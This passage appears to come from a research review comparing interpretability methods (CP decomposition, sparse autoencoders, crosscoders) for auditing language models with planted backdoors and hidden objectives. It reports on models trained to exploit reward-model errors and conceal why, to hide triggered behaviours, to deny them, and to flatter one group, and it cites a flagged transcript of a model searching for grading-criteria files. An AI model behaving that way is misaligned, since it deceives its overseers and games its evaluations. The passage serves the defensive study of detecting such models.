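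The test covered 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few written to be close to triggers. One suspect model responded with a Voldemort quotation when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On trigger prompts, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the benign average, compared with 3.7 for near misses. The method ranked the relevant groups near the top, scoring 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a model with a literal trigger string, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The method finds suspicious prompts without identifying any features, so an auditor could use it to choose the prompts for a CP fit.

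Tensor methods can also compare many models at once. Hossain and Oates (2024), in *TEN-GUARD*, applied PARAFAC2 to the final-layer activations of hundreds of image classifiers. They flagged a classifier as backdoored if its components correlated significantly with those of a known backdoored one. Their labels were correct for 81 to 92% of the classifiers, depending on the data set and network type. But the method needs a collection of known backdoored models, and it doesn't identify the trigger or what the backdoor does.

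### How audits have used sparse autoencoders

The best-known audit with SAEs is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to earn high scores from reward models, the systems that rate answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The training data included documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model with methods that included SAEs, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

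Later work with AI agents as auditors suggested that SAEs contributed less than they had seemed to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional paper. The agents may therefore have used the SAE mainly to search the training data.

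Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text and gave it to agents auditing a model of the same design. The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any setting. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Agents that could search only the early training data often entered "reward model" and found the relevant documents almost immediately. A tool that translates activations into sentences did help agents without access to training data, although the sentences sometimes contain invented details.

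Developers also use SAEs in routine assessments. Anthropic listed SAE features among the practical tools for its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking across samples of training transcripts. It flagged a transcript when a feature's activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. An AI model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, and people read the most concerning transcripts. In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria.

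In this kind of monitoring, people need the dictionary only to find the right transcripts. The evidence is the transcript itself, which a second reader can check without any SAE. People using a dictionary trained with a different seed might miss some transcripts, but that wouldn't weaken the evidence in the ones they did read.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested SAEs on many models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 behaviours and further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. SAEs provided little benefit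 on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them, up from 1 in 16, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. But with two of the helper-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

The SAE tool examined activations from 50 generic prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour with a narrow trigger. One model in the benchmark gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or change activations helped to find this, but asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation worked. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger to the agent in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model was trained. An auditor could use the same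 method to find prompts for a CP fit.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled more strictly for what an auditor could learn by asking the model. The study trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models explained their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict further decisions.

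When the models' explanations of their decisions were truthful, prompting for those explanations worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, methods that measure how strongly each input influences the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no reliable benefit, even with latents selected by their influence on the decision.

Zhong and colleagues found that the successful methods tracked which information drove the decision. The other tools' scores depended mostly on which fields the input contained and their values, whether or not the rule used those fields. This seriously weakens the premise that unique components correspond to something the model uses. CP is fitted to reconstruct activations, so its largest components will describe what the model represents, including information that has no effect on the answer.

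The researchers in these studies attribute the failures to agents that ignored or misread the evidence, SAEs that lacked the relevant concept, and scores unrelated to the decision. They don't report that different seeds led auditors to different conclusions, but they didn't test for this, and an SAE could lack a concept partly because of its random seed. A more reproducible method would not by itself fix the other two problems.

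Comparing a model with references may help more. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a sparse dictionary on four language models together and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth. They then trained a second SAE on what the dictionary could not reconstruct. To test the method, they planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models and ranked the latents by how much more active they were on relevant prompts than on controls. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best relevant latent from an ordinary SAE of matched size ranked 12th, and the best from a crosscoder ranked 9th.

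Suppressing the six directions with the strongest contrast reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, while the control answers still showed no sign of it. But the ranking relied on knowing which prompts would bring out the objective, so the experiment does not show that an auditor could find it without that knowledge. It still shows the value of removing what a model shares with others before looking for features, and an analyst could do the same before fitting a CP decomposition.

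### A head-to-head test

To test the argument directly, researchers could give several methods the same activations and see which ones help auditors find planted behaviours. The test could work as follows:

1. Train copies of one open model with different planted behaviours, using more than one training method. Keep some copies without any planted behaviour, so that false alarms count against a method.
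2. Store one array of tokens × layers × hidden dimensions for each copy, with the same scaling for all methods. Vary how often the trigger occurs, from 1 in 10 prompts to 1 in 1,000, and make a second version with the original model's activations subtracted.
3. Fit CP, sparse CP, a crosscoder and PCA to the full array. Fit ordinary SAEs to single layers of the same array.
4. Divide the prompts into two halves, with triggers in both, and fit each method to each half with ten random seeds. Differences between seeds on the same half come from the algorithm, while any further differences between the halves come from the prompts.
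5. Give the features to auditors who don't know the behaviours, with a fixed budget of time and queries. Another group should get the same budget but only be able to converse with the model.
6. Have the auditors predict what will happen when they suppress or amplify each suspicious feature. Test the predictions on new prompts, with random directions of the same size as controls.

A poorly made test model can change which interpretability method appears to work, so the planted behaviours need careful checks. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend testing whether the behaviour appears only with its trigger, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether its outputs and activations still look natural. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had reached 86% of their base model's score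 for chat quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked, and retraining raised both scores significantly. Where general abilities improved most, a tool that reads token predictions from intermediate layers also tended to become better at recovering the secret rule.

The test should compare CP with a crosscoder at equal numbers of features and again at equal numbers of stored values, because no single definition of equal size is fair. With 100 features each, auditors have the same number to read, but the crosscoder's directions contain about 32 times as many values as CP's layer and hidden profiles. Matching the number of values would give CP about 3,175 components for every 100 crosscoder latents.

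Giving every method the same small sample would also put SAEs at a disadvantage, as the results of Ghosh and colleagues show. A further round should let each method use as much data as it normally would, with the same limit on computing time.

CP would need more than high agreement between seeds to succeed, because PCA gives the same components every time. Auditors would also have to find more of the planted behaviours with CP than with PCA, SAEs or conversation alone, and predict the effects of interventions at least as accurately. If CP components matched across seeds and halves but the interventions failed, the components would describe the activations reproducibly without corresponding to what the model uses.
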